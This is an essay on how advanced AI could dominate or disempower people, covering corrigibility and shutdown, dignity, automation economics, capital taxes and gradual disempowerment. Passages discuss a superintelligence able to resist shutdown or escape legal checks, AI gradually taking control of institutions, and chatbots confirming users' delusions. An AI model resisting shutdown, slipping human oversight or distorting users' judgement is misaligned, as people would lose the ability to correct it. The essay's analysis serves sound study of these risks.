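Sparrow's test for domination is whether an AI could harm people if it wanted to. By that test, a corrigible superintelligence, which lets people switch it off, still dominates them if it accepts shutdown only because it is disposed to. People seem to control it, but it could resist if its disposition changed.

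The test may be too strict. In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Simpson pointed out that almost any group could band together and enslave a neighbour. If the ability to do so counts as domination, nobody has ever been free. Republicans can answer that a crowd must first organise, and that others can resist while it does. This answer doesn't help with a single superintelligence, which wouldn't need to persuade anyone. It helps more if many separate AI systems can check one another, though copies of the same model might share faults and act together very quickly.

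People must also be able to turn the AI off without causing a disaster. If it runs the hospitals, the power grid and the pension system, turning it off could kill thousands, so a threat to do so isn't credible. People born in 2150 would have a usable switch only if earlier generations had kept the skills and equipment to manage without the AI. Even then, the people who control the switch may dominate everyone else.

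Law could do more, since Pettit thinks that laws do not dominate citizens who can effectively contest them. If an AI works out pensions under rules that parliament passed, and anyone can appeal to a human court, its position is much like a civil servant's. But the court needs sources of information independent of the AI, and officers who will enforce a ruling against it. If the AI also briefs the judges and directs the police, the law binds it only as long as it agrees to be bound. Domination comes in degrees on Pettit's account, so weaker systems under strong courts may threaten freedom very little. The threat depends on how far the AI's power exceeds that of the institutions around it, and making the AI kinder does not change this.

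A more radical solution is to build an AI that cannot want to act against people. Sparrow accepts that freedom would require this, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he questions whether a machine with them would still be an agent. Luck answers the second doubt well by pointing out that a decent person cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and is no less an agent for that. Sparrow's more practical worry is that the AI's fixed idea of human interests would gradually diverge from people's own. Later generations would then live under an AI that could not do anything it understood as harming them, and they would have no way to correct its understanding.

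### What would be left to do

People could be free of domination and still find that nothing they did made any difference. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways this might happen. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to cook, exercise, study and raise children. In "deep redundancy", those reasons weaken too. A drug keeps people fit without exercise, a device gives them knowledge without study, and a robot looks after a child better than the parents can.

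Bostrom thinks people could still enjoy themselves intensely, have rich experiences, such as listening closely to great music, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get the ball into the hole without carrying it there. Other purposes would come from other people and from tradition. If a dying woman wants her son to speak at her funeral, a machine can't do it for him, however well it speaks.

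The philosopher John Danaher reached a partly similar view in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that paid work is bad for most people and that society should welcome its end. But he worries about automation outside work, because it can cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. People who once helped to cure diseases or reform laws would only watch AI do it. Danaher considers a "cyborg utopia", in which people upgrade themselves to keep up with machines, but prefers a "virtual utopia" built largely around games. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

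Chess offers some evidence that people can value their achievements even when machines outperform them. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and millions of people still play against one another. But most players also have jobs, families and causes, so chess is weak evidence that people would be content if machines outperformed them at everything.

In another paper from 2019, Danaher describes a "crisis of moral patiency". A moral agent acts and takes responsibility, while a moral patient receives good or bad treatment. He fears that people who rely on machines for everything will become mainly moral patients. This resembles Sparrow's picture of the pet, but it could happen without a master, because people found it easier to let machines act.

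Many philosophers would object that human worth never rested on usefulness. Immanuel Kant argued that persons have a dignity rather than a price, because nothing of equal value can replace them. A newborn baby has worth though it produces nothing, and a miner keeps his rights when he retires. The objection is right about worth, but it doesn't settle what people would do all day, and a person with full moral worth can still have an empty life.

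Nor does it guarantee that anyone will respect that worth. In 1970 the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined "Nowheresville", a town whose people are very kind but have no rights. When one of them is treated badly, she may be sad or surprised, but it doesn't occur to her that she can demand anything. Feinberg suggested that human dignity may simply be the recognisable capacity to assert claims. A society under a kind superintelligence might be much like Nowheresville, with generous care that nobody could claim as a right. On this account, people who no longer work can keep their full dignity as long as somebody has to answer their complaints. That is harder to ensure once they have lost the leverage that workers have.

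### Dignity as a gift

Religious traditions give the most developed accounts of human worth that does not depend on ability. *Antiqua et nova*, which two Vatican departments published in January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis, describes human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, who has a body, lives in relationships and seeks truth and goodness. AI can match or exceed people at particular tasks, but the document regards it as a product of human intelligence rather than another form of it. It says people have worth because God created them in his image, so an unconscious patient has as much worth as a Nobel laureate, whatever their skills, achievements or success.

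If that is right, a machine that surpasses everyone at everything does not change human worth, though people can still fail to honour it. *Dignitas infinita*, a Vatican declaration of 2024, distinguishes the dignity that every person always has from social dignity, which depends on living conditions and which poverty or oppression can damage. On the Catholic view, then, people under a benevolent AI would certainly keep the first kind of dignity, but might or might not live in a way that respected it.

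*Antiqua et nova* warns that automation can strip workers of their skills, put them under constant surveillance and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. It repeats Francis's view that technology should not increasingly replace human work, because work is part of how people grow. It also says that moral responsibility must stay with human beings and that no machine should ever choose to kill one. Catholic teaching also includes the principle of subsidiarity, stated by Pius XI in 1931, that a higher body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. Because the test is whether the smaller body can do the job, a town that runs its schools adequately should go on running them, even if a superintelligence would run them better.

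The document also suggests an answer to Luck's comparison with God. It warns that people may turn to AI as a substitute for God and become enslaved to something they made. So a believer can accept God's power over her but reject an AI's, because she thinks God has an authority that no artefact could have. Luck would be right that a believer can't accept Sparrow's premises as they stand. But she makes an exception only for God, which gives her no reason to welcome any other powerful and well-meaning ruler.

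The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII defended fair wages and workers' associations during industrialisation. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen the name Leo partly because AI poses new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour, as factories did in the 1890s.

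Like Catholics, a group of American evangelicals denied, in a 2019 statement of principles on AI, that a person's worth depends on their economic contribution. They added that people should not use AI as a reason to move towards lives of pure leisure, even if society became rich enough to allow it. Danaher, by contrast, would welcome this freedom from work. Someone without religious beliefs can reach the same view of worth through Kant, but has less reason to think that work is part of people's purpose.

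### What people already hand over

Researchers can partly measure whether people let machines act for them, as Danaher fears they will. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Relying on a machine does not by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but can still go where she wants.

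The researchers could not see what users really valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation was severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user systematically left moral judgements to it. In tests, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked, gives these approximate rates:

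| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row would still produce about 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1 per cent of those on software. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic interest and sent the texts unchanged. A few came back and expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

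Claude rarely pushed people into this. They asked it what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

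The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't determine why, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Later figures show that asking AI for advice has become ordinary. Anthropic sampled about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, and in about 38,000 of them, or 6 per cent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that in a study of roughly 250,000 conversations, more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks. But a consequential task need not be a moral one, and someone can delegate a tax return without handing over her judgement about how to live.

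Experiments suggest that people do not simply obey AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they gave. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI had more influence on people's answers to 18 moral dilemmas. A bare recommendation from an AI had relatively little effect, while one with reasons swayed people about as much as social pressure from other humans. The results may differ because participants had nothing to lose in the dilemmas, or because people hold firmer views about their own money.

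People also distinguish between kinds of authority. In one study in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered an AI either for checking that others followed moral rules or for making moral decisions itself. The average preference for AI was 47 for checking and 34 for deciding. Participants asked about checking more often mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, while those asked about deciding more often said that moral decisions need a human. This roughly matches the distinction republican theorists make between power bound by rules and power used at will.

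### From chatbots to a far more capable AI

The Claude study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person over years. It does establish that some people willingly give up their judgement to a system that has no power over them, and feel satisfied at the time. More capable AI would probably strengthen that tendency, because deferring to it would more often be sensible. Suppose a woman's own decisions about money and health turn out well 80 times in 100, and an AI's would turn out well 99 times. Following its advice would cut her mistakes from 20 to one, but after ten years of doing so she may be unable to recognise the mistake that remains. She also could not learn from the AI's record of success which of her aims ought to matter most.

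Better AI could also reduce the harm by noticing when a user relied on it too heavily and asking what she thought, if its makers trained it to. User ratings alone are unlikely to produce that behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest made such replies neither much more nor much less common.

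The study's measure, which compares what people do with what they value, would become unreliable for people not yet born. A child who grew up with an AI adviser might take her values from it, and then her beliefs, judgements and actions would all fit together. She might show no regret because she had never held any other view. Parents and schools also shape children's values, but there are many of them and they disagree, while a single AI could give the same advice to a whole generation.

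Conversation records cannot measure domination. A user today can close the window, ask a friend or try another company's model. Someone whose pension, medical care and police protection all depended on one AI could do none of these things, even if all her conversations with it were honest and left her judgement intact.

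## Who would receive the wealth

People can leave an adviser, human or AI, more easily if they have their own income. Most adults earn their income by doing work that other people need. If AI did that work, the pay would go to whoever owned the AI.

Alignment alone would not change who receives the wealth. Suppose a company takes in 100 a year, pays its workers 60 and leaves 40 for its shareholders. If it replaces the workers with an AI that costs 10 to run, the shareholders receive 90. The AI may have been honest, obeyed the law and done exactly what its owners value. If rivals bought the same AI, competition would pass some of the gain to customers, but none of it would reach the former workers as pay. An AI aligned with widely shared values would probably also let the shareholders keep the money, since most people think owners may keep what is legally theirs. An AI aligned with fair principles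 might advise a government to share the gains, but a parliament would still have to pass the tax.

Income could then become as unequal as ownership, which is much more unequal than pay. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half own 1 per cent, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If all income came from shares held in these proportions, an average household in the richest 1 per cent would receive 2,700 times as much as one in the poorer half.

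### Labour's share so far

The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital. Capital is everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. In rich countries, capital's share has historically ranged between 20 and 40 per cent.

In American businesses outside farming, labour's share of output was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.1 per cent, while hourly pay rose only 1.0 per cent after inflation.

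Profits, by contrast, have risen. American companies earned profits at an annual rate of $4.8 trillion in the second quarter, according to official data reported by the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The New York Sun's *Record Profits Boost Corporations While Employee Wages Barely Keep Pace With Inflation* reports that this is the largest share of national income in seven decades.

AI is only one possible cause. The Sun also credits tariff refunds and the Iran war, and Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* says labour's share has been falling for decades as unions weakened and factories moved abroad. Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947. If AI had already transformed the economy, productivity would presumably be growing faster.

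### A worked example

How labour's share of income changes as machines multiply depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. In an example from the economist Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is about 2.

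Economists often describe an economy like this with the formula

Y = [aK^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity is 1/(1−r). Suppose a is 0.4, r is 0.5 and L stays at 1. The elasticity is then 2.

When K is also 1, output is 1 and workers receive 0.6 of it. If K rises to 100, its square root is 10, so the bracket becomes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6, or 4.6, and output is 4.6 squared, or about 21. The wage is the extra output from a little more labour, which is 0.6 times the square root of output. It rises 4.6-fold, from 0.6 to 2.76, while labour's share of output falls from 60 per cent to 13 per cent.

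The result is very different if machines are of little use without people to run them. The second column below repeats the calculation with r = −1, an elasticity of 0.5.

| When capital rises from 1 to 100 | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 21 times as large | 1.7 times as large |
| Wages | 4.6 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| Labour's share | falls to 13% | rises to 99% |
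| Total income of capital owners | 46 times as large | falls by 97% |

Trammell and Patel compare the second case to a desert where a few people own every oasis. If they all keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that the owners end up poorer and everyone else gains.

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. His model requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, to be above 1. Most evidence puts it below 1, including a review of 2,419 estimates for the American economy that Trammell and Patel cite. They therefore think Piketty was wrong about the past, but they expect wealth to concentrate as he described once machines can run without people.

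### When wages fall outright

In this formula, adding machines never lowers wages. Even when r is 1, so that machines and people are fully interchangeable, output is 0.4K + 0.6L and the wage stays at 0.6 however many machines there are. Wages fall when machines become able to do what only people could do before. In the second column of the table, plentiful machines push the wage up to about 1.64, because every machine needs a worker. If those machines then became fully interchangeable with people, output would jump from 1.7 to 40.6 and the wage would drop back to 0.6.

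Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe the path to that point as a race in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Automation takes tasks away from workers, which pulls wages down. Meanwhile people save and invest in machines, and these make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Suppose that saving could sustain growth of 10 per cent a year in a fully automated economy, and that the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. Their formulas then give these long-run results:

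| Yearly rate of automation | Yearly growth of wages |
|---|---|
| 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 8% | 4% |
| above 10% | none, after a collapse |

Faster automation helps workers up to a point and then hurts them. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek summarises a scenario in which growth reaches 18 per cent a year, enough to double output about every four years, while labour's share of income falls dramatically. In a more aggressive scenario, full automation arrives within five years. The outcome depends on how complex the hardest human tasks turn out to be, which nobody can yet measure.

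In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale considers the economy after the transition, assuming that computers can do all valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. The economy then automates every "bottleneck" task, meaning one that growth cannot do without, but people may keep some of the others. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing power would go to more important tasks.

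Restrepo concludes that a person's wage would approach the value of the computing power needed to replace her. If the computing power needed to do a nurse's job is worth $60,000 a year in other uses, a hospital has no reason to replace her until she costs more than that. If it is worth only $600, her wage would fall towards $600. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare this to people trading with ants, which could be worthwhile even though people are far more capable. But the wage would not necessarily cover a person's food and housing.

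In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income would fall to zero even if wages held up, because computing power would keep growing and the number of workers would not. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) observe in *Discussion* that his results describe a world that already has AGI and abundant computing power. The results are therefore a poor guide to how workers would fare before then.

### Whether labour's share would reach zero

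Albrecht thinks labour's share of income would fall to zero only under an extreme assumption. Unless people become worthless at every task, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever. This would require the return on each additional machine to always cover both the value that machines lose each year and the reward that savers demand for waiting.

The worked example shows how much turns on this. With an elasticity of 2, the return on one more unit of capital starts at 40 per cent a year and sinks towards 16 per cent, but never below it. If savers want 5 per cent, the result depends on how fast machines lose value:

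| Value lost each year | Capital stops growing at | Labour's share by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 | 54% |
| 15% | 36 | 20% |
| 10% | never | heading to 0% |

Albrecht considers 30 per cent plausible for the most advanced AI hardware, since each new generation makes the last one obsolete. That would protect workers a good deal. However, the better machines that make older hardware obsolete should also raise the return on investment. Albrecht accepts that the two effects oppose each other and does not claim to know which is larger.

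Labour could also keep its share because people want some things from other people. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expects spending to move towards what he calls the "relational sector". He compares this to the shift of 40 per cent of American workers out of farming. A doctor might leave the diagnosis to a machine but still explain it to the patient. In an experiment Imas helped run, people paid much more for an art print by a human than for one by an AI, though this premium was much smaller when there were 500 copies of the human print.

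Even a mild taste for human services could lead people to spend most of their money on them, as Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines people who could get at most ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from human services. When each person has one unit of goods and one of services, human services take about 9 per cent of spending. If machine-made goods increase tenfold, human services take 99 per cent, because people have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want.

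Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Human work will compete for spending with other things that stay scarce, such as beaches and historical artefacts. Armies and lawyers will keep trying to outspend each other, and people may always want to buy more years of life. Time is also limited, so spending an evening listening to a human musician means giving up far more absorbing entertainment. In principle, one very rich person whose wants were never satisfied, such as a philanthropist who wanted to fill the universe with happy artificial minds, could push labour's share of the whole economy towards zero.

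These arguments rest on guesses about tastes that nobody has had the chance to develop. Imas is also asking a narrower question, about where spending and jobs will go in rich countries. He could be right about that for several decades, and Trammell could be right about what comes after.

### People born without capital

Today someone who inherits nothing can work, save and catch up. Older people's savings help her by paying for machines that raise her wages. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop under full automation. A child's wealth would then depend on how much her parents had, how many children they had, and what share of their wealth they passed on. Schooling and talent would hardly matter, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

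About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the children of such families would be the first to lose out. Many others own little besides a house, which is not used to make robots or run data centres. The most promising companies are often private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

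Differences in saving would also quickly widen gaps in wealth. Suppose two heirs start with equal fortunes that earn 20 per cent a year. If one reinvests nine-tenths of the income and the other half, the first will be about eight times richer after 30 years. Past fortunes usually shrank when a descendant squandered them, but AI trustees could prevent this by following a founder's instructions for centuries. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person receives everything, might reach 0.95 even without differences in saving. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

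Someone who inherits nothing would do better under the other models. In Korinek and Suh's slower cases, her wages would keep growing, so she could still save. If Albrecht is right and labour's share settled at 20 per cent, she would start with a fifth of the average income. On Restrepo's account, her wage might hold steady while the economy grew rapidly. If output grew by 18 per cent a year, the economy would be 27 times larger after 20 years. If Imas is right, her prospects would depend on how many people wanted her company or her art. Trammell warns that a few star performers might take most of the income from such work.

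This inequality could be unjust even if the poorest were better off than people are now. In the worked example, workers end up with 4.6 times their original pay, which matters a great deal and could satisfy someone who cares only about absolute living standards. But people usually defend large inequalities by saying that they reward effort and so benefit everyone, and this defence weakens when machines do all the work. There would still be a need to reward saving, but that hardly explains why one newborn should own a thousand times more than another. Relative wealth also decides who gets things that AI cannot multiply, such as land in a pleasant place, and it affects who holds political power.

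### The gap between countries

Poor countries have been catching up for about 75 years, largely because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive once modern equipment arrived. If machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income to stay roughly in proportion to the capital it starts with. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income. Foreigners also own much of the resource wealth in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

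In *The Next Great Divergence*, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compares this prospect to the nineteenth century. There was almost no income gap between regions in 1800, but the industrial powers were far ahead by 1900. UNDP reported in December 2025 that AI had 1.2 billion users, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries, but that two in three people used it in some rich countries, compared with about one in 20 in many poor ones. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, against 14.1 per cent in the South.

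Computing power for AI is less evenly spread across countries than the use of AI. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. This gap may affect income more than the gap in use does, because a student in Lagos who uses a chatbot gains knowledge but owns no part of the company that runs it.

How much she loses by that depends on who gets the profits. In a conversation with Patel in June 2026, Imas contrasted electricity, which mostly benefited the people who used it, with social media, whose owners kept much of the gain. Freely available models that stay only a few months behind the best ones would make AI more like electricity. Trammell and Imas think countries such as Nigeria should buy shares across the world economy now, perhaps through a state fund, while training people in case progress is slow. The advice is sensible, but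 a poor country has little to invest, and buying shares would leave it less money for services such as clinics.

At its present level, aid from rich countries is unlikely to fill the gap. Donor governments gave 0.33 per cent of their national income in 2024, less than half the United Nations target.

### Taxes on capital

Trammell and Patel propose a steep worldwide tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth. They consider it essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme under full automation. They admit it would slow growth by discouraging saving.

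Albrecht replies that workers would pay for such a tax. In the version of the worked example where machines lose 15 per cent of their value each year and savers want a 5 per cent return, capital settles at 36 and the wage at 1.8. If the state takes 2 per cent of all capital each year, machines have to earn 7 per cent to give savers the same return, so people build fewer of them. Capital then settles at 16 and the wage at 1.32. The tax raises 0.32 per worker, but each worker's wage falls by 0.48. A worldwide agreement would not prevent this, because savers can escape the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

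The calculation assumes that savers insist on a 5 per cent return. Many very rich people seem to save for other reasons, such as status or having nothing else they want to buy, and they might go on saving at a lower return. The objection also becomes weaker as wages shrink, because lower pay makes little difference to people who earn almost nothing from work. So Albrecht has the better argument about the next few years, and Trammell and Patel have the better one about a fully automated economy.

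Other taxes do less damage but achieve less. A flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving, but it would leave ownership concentrated. Land cannot move abroad, but a tax on land and other natural resources could not raise more than those resources earn. Inheritance tax looks more promising. About half of what people leave behind is money they did not live to spend, so taxing it should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. Trammell and Patel would use the revenue to top up small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every baby.

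National tax offices would have to collect all this, and investors can move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor splits her money equally between two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment in the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5 per cent annual return, or after a year at 100 per cent.

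Governments have sometimes cooperated to stop people and companies from escaping tax. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals. But in January 2026 they exempted American groups from its main rules after the US government objected. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so a tax on AI profits could hardly work without the United States.

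### Ownership for everyone

Governments could also give people capital directly. The United States has begun to do this through children's accounts created by a 2025 law. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents open an account, and the money is invested in an index fund of American shares. At a return of 7 per cent above inflation, it would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. At 20 per cent, which an AI boom might bring, it would grow to about $27,000. Children born after 2028 would receive the payment only if a later Congress extended it. Those who spend the money at 18 would also have none of it left to pass on.

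A public fund avoids that last problem, because nobody can sell their part of it. Alaska has invested some of its oil revenue since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital, which later generations will inherit, but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment from about $2,000 to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A national fund that held AI shares would need firmer rules, since people without wages might depend on it entirely. The government would also have to choose which companies to invest in, and a fund that missed the few most successful ones could fall far behind.

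### Promises from companies

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they reached a substantial fraction of world output. A company might sign because the promise costs little today and earns goodwill. If it promised a fifth of its annual profits above $1 trillion and went on to make $3 trillion a year, it would owe $400 billion a year, about twice what rich countries spend on aid.

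OpenAI's history shows how a company can change such a promise before it has to keep it. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned everything beyond that to its non-profit parent. It abolished the cap when it reorganised in October 2025 and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent. That stake could be worth more than the old arrangement if profits are merely large, but the non-profit will get far less if they are enormous, as the cap was meant to address. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could review the change because a charity was involved, and they accepted it after negotiating conditions.

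Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. They would choose the recipients, and people who received nothing would have no claim against them. A windfall clause could be stronger if it were a contract that named who would be paid and who could sue. Governments are best placed to demand such contracts while companies still need their permission to build data centres and power lines.

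## Who would hold power

A company that needs a government's permission to build a data centre has to bargain with that government. Similarly, governments have had to bargain with the people they rule because they needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate.

In March 1920, rebel troops seized the government quarter of Berlin and made a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. The regular army would not fire on them, but senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and about 12 million workers went on strike. He gave up within five days. If AI systems loyal to Kapp had been able to do the work of everyone who refused to cooperate, he might well have stayed in power.

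Alignment makes this problem worse in one respect. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI that might disobey him would still need people to keep the AI in check. The more reliably the AI did what he wanted, the fewer people he would have to persuade.

Workers could become much richer and still lose most of the power that comes from being able to refuse work. The formula from the discussion of wages gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. In the example where firms readily swap workers for machines, a strike by every worker would at first cut output by 84 per cent. After capital had grown a hundredfold, wages would be 4.6 times as high, but the same strike would cut output by only 24 per cent. If machines then became fully interchangeable with people, it would cut output by 1.5 per cent.

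A government that loses an election leaves partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed. Once AI did their jobs, people could still vote, but the result would take effect only if the AI treated it as binding.

### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any person or AI trying to take it from them. AI could weaken both the explicit controls people have, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the implicit control they have because the economy, the state and culture cannot run without them.

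People have economic influence as workers and customers. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its rivals have to follow or shrink. People who lose their wages spend less, so firms cater more to other buyers, such as governments and other firms. Production could keep growing while less and less of it served people without capital.

The state depends on people for taxes, administration and force. If most revenue came from AI companies, ministers would have more reason to please those companies than to pay for schools. AI could also replace the people who draft laws, decide benefit claims and police the streets. The state would then have no officials or police officers who could leak a document or refuse to fire on a crowd.

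Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them or lose ground to beliefs that kept a community fed and productive. AI can write stories, run news channels and keep people company, and the ideas it spreads can survive without people who are able to work. An ideology that treated human control as an outdated prejudice could flourish even if it harmed everyone who adopted it.

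Each change makes the others harder to resist. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and governments that depend on the taxes they pay will hesitate to restrain them. People who have grown up with AI advisers may see no reason to object.

This can happen even when every AI obeys its user. Suppose a finance ministry tells its AI to raise revenue, a manufacturer tells its AI to raise profits, and a broadcaster tells its AI to hold viewers' attention. The ministry's AI recommends tax breaks for automated factories. The manufacturer's AI closes the last plant that employs people, and the broadcaster's AI finds that viewers prefer entertainment to news about the closure. All three users get what they asked for, but the town around the plant loses its jobs and its influence over all three institutions.

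Kulveit and colleagues think such a loss could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction, because human life takes resources that AI-run organisations could use for other things. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. By contrast, Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring unprecedented freedom.

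### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. Governments and companies invest in people partly because people repay the investment in taxes and profits. If AI supplied the money instead, that incentive would disappear. They compare this to the "resource curse" in rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and often neglect their citizens.

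The evidence from oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

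The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain the difference by the threat of revolt. All rulers want to stay in power, and they spend on welfare when that threat is serious. Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the south, so his subjects had leverage even though the state did not need their taxes.

Drago and Laine accept this account but doubt that it would help people under an autocrat with advanced AI. Surveillance could expose a revolt before it began, and autonomous drones could defeat it. The ruler could also withdraw any concessions later. On this point AI looks more dangerous than oil, because an oil state still needs people to guard the wells and the palace. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate a workforce.

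Democracies have done better. Norway's oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. A 2019 study they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

Researchers dispute even the average effect. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some since 1800, and found that resource wealth generally did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go to a government directly, to many taxpayers or to a few firms.

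The comparison with oil states therefore supports a warning about timing more than a prediction that governments will neglect their citizens. Countries that have strong institutions before the money arrives can probably keep them for a while. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Every oil state has still needed workers or soldiers, so none shows what happens when a government needs neither.

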